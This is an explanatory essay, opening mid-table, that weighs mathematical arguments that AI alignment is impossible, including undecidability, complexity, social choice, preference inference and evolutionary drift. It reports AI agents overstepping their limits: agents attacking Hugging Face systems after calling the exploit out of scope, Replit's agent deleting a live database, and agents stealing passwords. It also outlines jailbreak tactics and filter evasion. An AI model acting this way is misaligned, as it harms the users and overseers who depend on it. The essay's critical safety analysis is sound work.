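| Theorem | Its conditions, and any that real systems don't meet | None |
| Task or method | Any method that avoids the difficulty | Method: a system with more data might avoid it |
| Missing ingredient | The jobs it does, and substitutes for each | Early news of outbreaks, which public health reports might supply |
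| What would change | A decision, and who would make it | The hospital tests the system on past outbreaks before using it |
| Verdict | Out or matters, with confidence before and after discussion | Matters for this method (medium confidence, then strong) |
| Surviving part | True premises that may cause trouble elsewhere | Good results on past data don't guarantee good results later |
| Reopen if | Evidence that would change the verdict | The system does as well as pharmacists on records of several outbreaks |

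## Claims that alignment cannot be verified

Since 2016, several papers have used theorems from logic and computer science to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Some conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They predict that any method for certifying AI systems will approve some dangerous ones, reject some safe ones, or never finish. This is true of methods that must handle every possible program, but it is much less clear how far it applies to the particular systems people build.

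### Rice's theorem and the harm detector

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting theorem to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as never outputting a password, but not properties of the code itself, such as being under 100 lines long. If some programs have a covered property and others don't, no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

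Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021. Suppose someone had a detector that could take any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. To find out whether some program P halts, we could write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run P in isolation, so that it can't affect the outside world.
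2. When P finishes, open the floodgates of a dam above a town.

If P halts, Q then floods the town. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step and harms nobody. Q is therefore harmful exactly when P halts, so we could use the detector's output on Q to determine whether P halts. We could do this for any P, so the detector would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such detector exists.

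The proof is sound. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from it that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assume such a machine could run any program on any input, so predicting whether it will do harm would require solving every case of the halting problem. They call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise".

That last condition makes containment much harder than it needs to be. An engineer who reads Q will notice the instruction to open the floodgates and refuse to run it, without knowing whether P halts. If P would have run forever, the engineer has refused a harmless program, but the refusal does no harm. A cautious checker can do the same, approving only programs it can prove harmless. The theorem allows a checker that never approves a harmful program, as long as it sometimes refuses a harmless one. An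 engineer would want to know how many useful programs such a checker would have to refuse, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Rice's theorem applies to all software, including provably correct compilers such as CompCert, so it can't by itself explain why AI would be a special case.

Whether a program halts is undecidable in general, but one of the paper's own examples shows that particular cases can still be solved. A "busy beaver" is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size and then halts. In 2016 there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if such tiny programs are this hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that no five-state program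 that halts runs for longer than one that two researchers found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people use their phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what such a machine might be able to do, and they say that computability theory can't settle the question.

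In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). The report credits a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but names no authors and describes no new theorem. The study is probably the paper in which Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953. A month earlier, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence") had also presented the theorem as a reason why no AI could ever guarantee that another was safe. Developers have built reliable software under this limit since 1953, but readers of either report could easily think that researchers had just discovered it.

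### From incompleteness to misalignment

Other papers start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue roughly that a general AI must be able to carry out any computation, and that by Gödel's theorem, a system that powerful will encounter truths it can't prove. They say it will then have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. Any system that supervises it will have the same weakness, so they conclude that full alignment is impossible.

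An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and its calculator app is still predictable. More importantly, a system can be unpredictable without being misaligned. People who write a chess program usually can't predict its next move, but they can make sure the move is legal. To get from incompleteness to misalignment, someone would have to show that the behaviour we can't predict includes the behaviour we care about.

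Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose accepting misalignment and creating many AI systems with different aims, so that none dominates. They reason that the probability of all of them turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five systems has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41%, so the plan depends on the others being able to stop it. Systems trained on similar data with similar methods are also unlikely to fail independently. And if undecidability made a single AI uncontrollable, it would make the group uncontrollable too, since one program could run all of its members.

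The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), includes an experiment in which language models debated ten ethical topics. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues analysed 1,029 comments and found that open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. However, a human provoked the proprietary models while other AI agents provoked the open ones, so the result may partly reflect who did the provoking. The experiment measured how much opinions varied in conversation, but it did not test whether one model could prevent another from doing harm, as the proposal requires.

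In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the filters meant to block harmful requests to a chatbot. Vassilev proves that for any program that checks proofs about prohibited prompts, there is a true statement of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is more than n bits long" that the program can't verify.

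The proof adapts a result by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose the checker could verify a statement like this with n equal to one billion. A short program could search through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified statement, then output its prompt, x. This program would consist of some fixed instructions and the number one billion, which takes only 30 bits to write. A program far shorter than a billion bits would therefore output x, so the verified statement would be false. So a reliable checker can't verify any such statement once n is large enough, even though infinitely many are true.

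Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. That doesn't follow, because the truth that the checker can't verify is about how short a program could produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail blocks it. For example, a library chatbot could accept only 100 approved questions and block everything else. Its filter couldn't verify such truths about program length either, but no prohibited prompt would get through.

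The paper's practical examples support its warning much better than its argument from Gödel does. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a request for an academic discussion, or a request for help with a crime. Attackers also hide forbidden words in pictures made of text characters, or begin with innocent questions and escalate gradually. A chatbot that answers open-ended questions can't avoid this ambiguity with a short list. Vassilev advises defenders to keep looking for new attacks and to update their policies as they find them, which is good advice that doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

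### Checks that would take too long

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. If we knew which units were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units can each either pass on a number or output 0, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

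*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of certain neural networks is NP-complete. One such property is that no input in a given range produces an output above a given limit. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

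This too is a worst-case result. Katz and colleagues presented it in the same paper as Reluplex, a program that checks ReLU networks. They used Reluplex to prove properties of 300-ReLU networks that other researchers had designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Reluplex could rule out huge numbers of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations together, so it didn't have to go through them all.

The October news report overlooks this possibility. It says that a computer would need 77 years to find the shortest route through 20 cities, and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30 cities, but these figures assume trying every route, which isn't necessary. In 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The report itself mentions that delivery companies plan good routes for thousands of trucks in seconds. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post for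 people who teach the subject, describes NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas textbooks once implied giving up.

Language models are much harder to verify than collision-avoidance networks. Großmann cites a 2026 result about simplified transformers in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Checking even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst cases any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann uses these results as part of a wider argument against treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all, but notes that they don't make every restricted system hard to check.

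Großmann also cites a result that is more worrying for current practice. In 2026 Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Companies often put a small filter in front of a large model, and an attacker may be able to disguise a request so that only the large model can decode it. The proof concerns specially constructed models, so it doesn't show how often this will happen. But it gives developers a reason to check what a model does as well as what people ask it.

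### Are safe systems too rare to find?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The most striking treats each possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space. Yao argues that if even one safety rule depends on facts missing from the training data, the perfectly safe settings have measure zero. They take up no volume in the space, just as a line has no area, so a setting picked at random would have zero probability of being perfectly safe.

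But developers don't pick settings at random, and things with measure zero can be easy to find. The fractions between 0 and 1 have measure zero among all the numbers in that range, yet anyone can write down ½. The paper defines harm only in terms of a system's output, so a program that always prints "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe as long as that sentence is harmless. Such programs are extremely rare among all possible programs, but writing one takes a single line. The program is useless, so the example shows only that a safe program can be easy to find even when safe programs are rare.

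The argument also depends on requiring perfect safety, meaning that the system never causes harm on any input. Suppose a system has one adjustable setting between 0 and 1 and is perfectly safe only at exactly 0.5. The safe range then has length zero. If every setting within 0.01 of 0.5 is safe enough, the safe range has length 0.02, and a setting chosen uniformly at random will fall within it 2% of the time.

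The same is true of larger networks if small changes to the weights cause only small changes in how often the network fails. Every perfectly safe network is then surrounded by nearly safe ones, and together they take up some volume. Yao holds that the impossibility results extend to systems with a small error rate, but the measure-zero result can't extend to networks that meet this condition. Nearly safe settings might still be a tiny fraction of the total, so whether we get a nearly safe network depends on how well training finds them, which we can't learn from geometry.

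The paper starts from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but teaching a system to be safe would require examples that cover all the rules, which nobody can produce without listing them. But nobody can list all the rules for recognising handwriting or translating a novel either, and machines learned to do both from incomplete examples. Those machines make mistakes, so the paradox does count against perfect safety, but the paper draws a much stronger conclusion.

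Yao makes a better point about how much error people should tolerate. Safety engineers often require accidents that could kill more people to be rarer. Under one common rule, an accident that could kill 1,000 times as many people must be 1,000 times less likely. So as AI systems become capable of greater harm, the acceptable failure rate falls towards zero. For any actual system it stays above zero, but it may become too small to confirm by testing. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. For the worst accidents, developers need some reason besides test results to trust a system.

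### Building a system to be checkable

A system's design can make it possible to verify that the system has a certain property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They imagine an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verifier approves, so the verifier is wrong either way. But they stress that this result is about arbitrary AIs. Developers can start with components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all of which will have the property.

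A simple example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training doesn't guarantee that its answers will lie between 0 and 1, but its developers can add a final step that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. They can then prove that every answer is in the right range without understanding the network.

Melo and colleagues generalise this with a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. The system releases the network's output if the judge approves it, and otherwise releases a stock answer that the judge is known to approve. Everything the system releases therefore has the judge's approval, however bad the network is.

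The method works only if the network eventually produces an output for the judge to assess. The simplest networks always do, because they perform a fixed number of calculations. A language model adds one piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. An agent runs a language model repeatedly in a loop, which needs its own limit.

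This reply refutes the claim that provably aligned AI is impossible in principle, but it has considerable drawbacks, the greatest of which is the need for a judge. The judge for the cat network is a single line of code, but nobody knows how to write a program that correctly identifies every deceptive answer to a customer. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists. The closest thing developers have today is a filter that learned from examples, and it comes with no guarantee either.

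Stock answers also make a system less useful. If the judge rejects three outputs in ten, users get no real help with those requests. A judge that assesses outputs separately can also miss a plan made of harmless-looking steps. An agent might look up a company's suppliers, draft an invoice and then change one bank account number, and each step could pass on its own.

Guaranteed halting achieves less than the paper's title suggests. A program can do damage in its first second and then halt. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned, and that checking may still be impractical. For example, checking every possible input of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, would take around 40 billion years at a trillion checks a second. Limits on running time are useful mainly because they restrict how much an unattended system can do.

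### Systems that are general, opaque and changing

A counter-reply is that the AI systems people worry about are nothing like a cat detector with a limited output. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that methods for verifying restricted programs can't help with a superintelligence, because a machine meant to cure epidemics or end poverty has to take in the state of the whole world. Today's language models also weren't built from components with proven properties. Computational Complexity adds that programmers used to know how a well-designed program was supposed to work, but with neural networks they can mostly only look at inputs and outputs.

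*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. An exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but an AI that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every safety property, whether it holds in all of these systems.

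This is correct, but it's still possible to prove that one particular property holds in infinitely many systems. Mathematicians routinely prove things about infinitely many cases, such as that the sum of any two even numbers is even. Melo and colleagues need proofs only about systems built according to their rules.

In the paper's main result, Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to a system's property of remaining safe after rewriting itself. For certain kinds of self-modification, the theorem implies that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every system, whether its next rewrite will keep it safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

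That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a hospital's ordering system rewrites its forecasting code every night but can't rewrite its last step, which reduces any order above 1,000 boxes to 1,000. However long the system keeps changing, no version of it will order more than 1,000 boxes. Gumbau Mezquita could correctly answer that this isn't unrestricted self-modification. But then the conflict is between lasting guarantees and *unrestricted* self-modification, and a system with one step it can't change might still be able to do almost anything people want.

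Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor good enough to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking. This assumes that the supervisor has to work everything out for itself. If the supervised system must supply a proof, the supervisor can be much simpler. Lean's proof checker, for example, is tiny compared with the AI systems whose proofs it checks. But somebody has to state precisely what the proof should establish, which is much easier for a conjecture about prime numbers than for good behaviour.

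The hospital example also addresses part of the worry about opacity. The limit of 1,000 boxes holds whichever model makes the forecasts, so developers can prove it without understanding the model. They can prove similar limits on how much money an agent can spend or which files it can open. These proofs work even for very general systems because they concern the simple code between the system and the world.

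Proofs about simple code don't cover everything. A limit on the size of an order doesn't ensure that a hospital orders the right medicine, and no simple piece of code can ensure that a model gives honest advice. A proof also depends on assumptions about the system around the code. An access rule may be provably correct and still fail if an agent steals an authorised person's password, as the agents in Suleyman's account did.

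People have to rely on evidence for whatever these proofs don't cover. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. Most of us trust the record, but airlines built it over many millions of flights, and a newly trained model has none. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a certificate for one version of a system doesn't automatically apply to the next, which is useful even for people who never use formal proofs. Developers who update a model every few weeks need to keep testing it and to limit what it can do while they still have little evidence.

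The valid part of these objections is that no procedure can correctly sort every AI system into safe and unsafe. Anyone who offers such a procedure is mistaken or dishonest, and nobody could comply with a law that required one. A regulator can instead ask each developer to show why a particular system is safe enough, which gives developers a reason to build systems they can make that case for. Nobody will be able to show that some systems are either safe or unsafe, so the regulator also has to decide whether to allow them. It will block some harmless systems if it refuses them all, and approve some harmful ones if it allows them all. The theorems guarantee that any general rule for approving systems involves this choice, but they don't determine which error is worse.

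## Claims that conflicting values, trade-offs or evolution rule alignment out

Even if engineers could verify any property of any AI system, they would still have to decide which properties it should have. Some arguments against alignment start from this problem. Others hold that a well-designed system would inevitably help the wrong people, or that its good behaviour wouldn't last. None of these arguments depends on undecidability, so the replies to arguments from Rice's theorem don't address them.

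### Conflicting preferences and Arrow's theorem

Three people have to agree on how a chatbot should handle medical questions. It could answer directly, answer with warnings, or refer the user to a doctor. They rank the options as follows:

- Ana: answer, warn, refer.
- Ben: warn, refer, answer.
- Cleo: refer, answer, warn.

Ana and Cleo prefer answering to warning, Ana and Ben prefer warning to referring, and Ben and Cleo prefer referring to answering. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three members would prefer a different one.

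In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't limited to majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
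- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on any third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Großmann cites a 2018 paper in which Peter Eckersley used impossibility results about social choice to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

The theorem does describe something that happens in practice. Developers often train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward model, the trained model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative.

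Borda scores violate Arrow's third condition. Suppose three of five people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Then we add Z, a clumsy paraphrase of Y that all five rank just below Y. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 60% with Z, so it averages 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, which averages 70%. Y is now ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which can easily produce many versions of one answer.

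This is a real defect, and developers can reduce it by choosing a different rule or removing near-copies. But Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can fully meet all four conditions. The theorem applies equally to elections and committees, and we don't conclude from it that people can't govern themselves.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so a rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid his result. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Stuart Russell calls plural values "far from impossible to handle" and gives the example of an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. That requires comparing how much different people care, which is controversial. A chatbot could also answer Ana directly and refer Cleo to a doctor, so that they don't need a collective ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this kind of personalisation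 among the alternatives to pooling everyone's judgements.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that developers choose from the possible settings of a model's parameters, rather than from a short list of options, which makes the classical results of social choice theory harder to apply. It also proves that a single model can match the expected effects of a "random dictatorship", which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. That rule gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want.

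Another reply is to aim for a fair process instead of a single correct set of values. Großmann attributes this proposal to Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, and answers that we would then have to define a fair process. That's true, but defining a fair process may be easier than finding the correct values. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo could agree to draw lots without agreeing about medical advice.

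Most of the failures that worry alignment researchers don't involve this sort of conflict. No one involved wanted Replit's agent to delete a live database, so there were no competing preferences to combine. Arrow's theorem therefore gives us no reason to think alignment is impossible. Still, anyone who trains one model for many people is using some rule to settle their disagreements, and should choose it deliberately. It also matters whom they ask. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a model trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't reflect society's preferences.

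### Inferring goals from behaviour

Even one person's values may be hard to specify. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's argument that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a machine's objective.

Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. "I think it's about time," he told The Information, which published *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA, he called machines perfectly aligned with people an unattainable goal and regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014. He compared the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A fixed goal works for a robot that can only roll around a laboratory and greet visitors, because its designers can foresee most of what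 it might do, but the same approach becomes dangerous when a system can do far more.

Russell objects to fixing a complete goal in advance and then leaving the machine to pursue it. The headline reads like a claim that nobody can build safe AI, but Russell also called for compulsory government certification before release, as for passenger aircraft, which would make little sense if no system could ever pass.

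In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes an alternative in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour would be its ultimate source of information about them.

This proposal runs into a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. People make mistakes, so a machine that watches them has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. Consider a man who buys bread instead of cake every morning. At least three explanations fit:

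- He likes bread, and he is perfectly good at getting what he likes.
- He likes cake, and he is perfectly bad at getting what he likes.
- He doesn't care, and he buys bread whatever his preferences are.

A machine that accepted the second explanation would helpfully bring him cake.

The same thing happens with any behaviour. Let R be a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, and let p be a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. We can define an opposite planner, −p, that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then:

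(−p)(−R) = p(R)

For every explanation of someone's behaviour, there is another that attributes the opposite goals to them and predicts exactly the same actions. Watching the person for longer doesn't help a machine choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help here either, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description. The sensible explanation may even be one of the more complicated ones. A realistic account of human error has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The explanation "he wants whatever he does" is much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that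 the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they argue only informally that the sensible one is more complicated.

Without further assumptions, any action the machine takes to help could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, because some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make it that bad.

However, people constantly work out what others want, and they often agree about it, so the result can't mean that this is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For instance, most of us assume that a person who trips on a step didn't want to fall. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, but designers can build them in, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair".

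Language models have probably made this easier in practice, because they learn from text in which many people explain their wishes and regret their mistakes. The theorem still applies, since writing is behaviour too, and a person who always wrote the opposite of what they meant could produce the same words. Developers therefore have to assume that people mostly mean what they write. That seems safe, but other assumptions are more contentious. If someone opens a gambling app 40 times a day, a designer who treats every action as a preference will build an assistant that makes gambling easier, while one who treats the habit as a mistake might build an assistant that discourages it.

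The theorem therefore applies only to alignment methods that rely on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. In practice, anyone who builds a system to learn what people want should write down the system's assumptions about human error, then test the system on cases where people's actions differ from their considered wishes.

### Advice that attackers can read

Even a chatbot that understood its honest users perfectly could still have dishonest ones. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy, and asked what to look out for. Claude listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

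A cleverer answer might help the victim without helping the bully. To find out whether that is always possible, they modelled the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that is better at calculating than either of them gives advice. They proved that three conditions can't all hold:

- The advice always enables the defender to find her best strategy.
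- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find his.
- The AI can't tell who is asking, and both sides can read and understand its advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations. In almost all games of this kind, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving such a system. Computer scientists believe solving linear systems is an easier kind of problem than finding the attacker's strategy from scratch.

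One of their examples shows how advice can leak information. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and the attacker sends a force with half the guards' total strength to one site. The stronger side wins. Ties are settled by chance at the left site and go to the defender at the right. If the guards can be split into two equally strong groups (as with strengths 3, 5 and 8, but not 2, 5 and 9), the attacker should choose the left site two-thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. With hundreds of guards, no known method can always determine quickly whether an equal split exists. But if the AI gives the defender her best plan, the attacker can find out by adding up the numbers in it.

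Software security has a similar problem. Großmann describes a model that builds a chat application and avoids one function in a popular encryption library because it has noticed a flaw there. The model never attacks anything, but its odd workaround may help an attacker find the flaw.

The theorem is about giving the defender complete help in every game, so partial help may still favour her. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. If everyone knows the situation, the defender is sure to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals either nothing or everything, each side wins half the time. If it reveals only the situations that favour the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time.

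Selective advice can also backfire when the two sides' interests aren't completely opposed. In another example, an AI tells everyone when a defender is strong, which deters attackers. But when the AI says nothing, attackers infer that the defender is weak. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

The theorem's conditions are also a list of things developers could give up. They can drop the third condition by finding out who is asking. Companies already restrict early access to some powerful models to approved users, and a chatbot can ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully could. An attacker may lie, or behave well for weeks to earn trust, so this works only as far as the AI can check what people tell it or make pretending difficult. Developers can instead give up complete helpfulness by making risky advice less precise,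 but competition for customers discourages that.

Real conflicts are rarely this pure, and no actual AI has the unlimited powers of the one in the model. The objection still matters for alignment because it gives developers a reason to stop looking for a wording that will always help only the right people. They are more likely to make progress by verifying users or deciding how much help to withhold. The objection falls well short of showing that safe AI is impossible, and Mattsson and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

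### Evolution and self-sustaining machines

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even a system that starts out aligned won't stay that way. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after their theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, goes as far as predicting the end of all carbon-based life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

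1. Machines become self-sufficient, so they can maintain and reproduce all their own parts without people.
2. The parts vary. Those whose effects happen to help them last and multiply become more common.
3. Machines and living things need different conditions. Computer hardware, for example, can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that machines have on the world.
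5. The effects that suit machines therefore build up until people can't survive.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* distinguishes the goals a machine pursues from the needs that selection favours from outside the machine. On this view, giving every machine excellent goals wouldn't be enough. The argument differs from Russell's point that a capable system will tend to protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal.

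The second step is plausible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. A population of self-copying machines could meet all three. Even a variant with a small advantage would then become common. If it starts as one in a million and multiplies 1% faster than the rest in each generation, it will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations.

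But selection doesn't have to favour what machines need. If inspectors remove 2% of that variant in every generation, it shrinks by about 1% a generation instead of growing. Farmers have used the same principle for thousands of years by choosing which wheat to sow. The argument depends on its fourth step, and specifically on whether anyone can remove harmful variants faster than they spread. No control system can correct every effect, but it may only need to correct enough of the dangerous ones, and the argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

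Critics add that designers can give machines the restraint that people evolved, and that AI depends on us as it develops. Defenders reply that nearly every machine would have to show this restraint, since the exceptions would multiply. They could also point out that inspectors can't remove a variant they don't recognise as harmful.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supports a more moderate version, in which natural selection can favour alignment while AI systems need people in order to grow, but can eventually eliminate alignment once they don't. People can make alignment more advantageous by restricting systems that seem to serve themselves, although selection may also erode people's willingness to keep doing this. When the restrictions end, selection again favours whatever reproduces best. The first premise of Landry and Ellen's argument is therefore especially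 important, because the argument applies to machines that, unlike wheat, can reproduce without people.

Earlier writing on the subject was also less absolute. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AIs will probably be selfish, but allows that humans might always control which AIs are fittest. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a sympathetic summary of Landry and Ellen's argument, takes no position on whether the argument is correct.

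The argument does not yet prove that alignment is impossible, because its most important premise is a claim about how strong two opposing pressures are. It also gives no date for "eventually", so no period of safety could count against it. Researchers could test a narrower claim by releasing self-copying programs in a closed simulation and measuring whether inspectors can keep harmful variants rare. Even so, a system that is aligned when it is released may have descendants that aren't, which is a reason for people to keep control of the factories, power supplies and data centres that AI needs to reproduce.

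### Großmann's three claims

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann combines several of these worries, claiming that alignment isn't well defined, isn't solvable where it is defined, and wouldn't be sufficient even if it were solved.

The case for the first claim is that human values vary, conflict and change. AI may change them too, for instance by getting people used to machines that act independently, so a system could help change the standard people judge it by. Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened later. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000 as its developers wanted, later harm from transformers wouldn't make it misaligned. People should set the target in advance.

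That is good advice, but an idea that is vague in borderline cases can still be clear in others. The paper's introduction describes an incident in which AI agents attacked systems at the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it. The intention was clear enough for the agent to describe it correctly, and nobody needed a theory of human values to see what had gone wrong.

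The second claim is weaker than it sounds. Großmann writes, "We do not argue that every alignment problem is unsolvable", and accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. The paper denies that alignment can be guaranteed in general for systems used in open-ended settings, but concedes that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. It warns that rare failures can add up at scale, but doesn't estimate how often they would happen or how much harm they would do.

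The third claim is the most useful. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the document that sets out Claude's values. Groups of these models met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. In work by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform drove populations of agents to the opposite of the position each agent would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. But the studies give developers a reason to test groups of agents as well as single ones, so this part of the claim bears on alignment.

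Another part concerns harm that can occur even when every system does what its users intend. In predictive policing, officers sent to an area record more crime there, which may lead the software to send even more officers. AI can also make it so easy to write official complaints or comments that a public office can't keep up. Accepting these points shouldn't change how far we expect a system to do what people intend, so by that measure they don't bear on capability or alignment. They matter for public policy, and would even if alignment were easy.

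Großmann asks readers to treat safety as continuous work. Developers should monitor their systems' effects on society after release, and they and the affected institutions should be ready to coordinate a quick response. The people who deploy agents should remain identifiable and accountable. Above all, Großmann doesn't want these measures to wait for a solution to alignment that may never come.

Very little of this depends on alignment being impossible, and someone who expects researchers to make good progress could support every one of these measures. The paper also criticises MIRI for proposing to halt AI development until alignment has been solved, because this treats alignment as a problem with a final solution. But the lack of any guarantee that a very capable system is safe could equally be a reason never to build one. The choice between a halt and continuous adaptation depends on whether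 society could recover from the failures. A public office can recover from a flood of automated complaints, but people could not adapt after permanently losing control of AI.

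## Claims that alignment is trivial or unnecessary

People also argue from general principles that alignment will take little or no deliberate work. These arguments need the same tests as claims that alignment is impossible, because developers who wrongly accept a reassuring argument may stop looking for problems.

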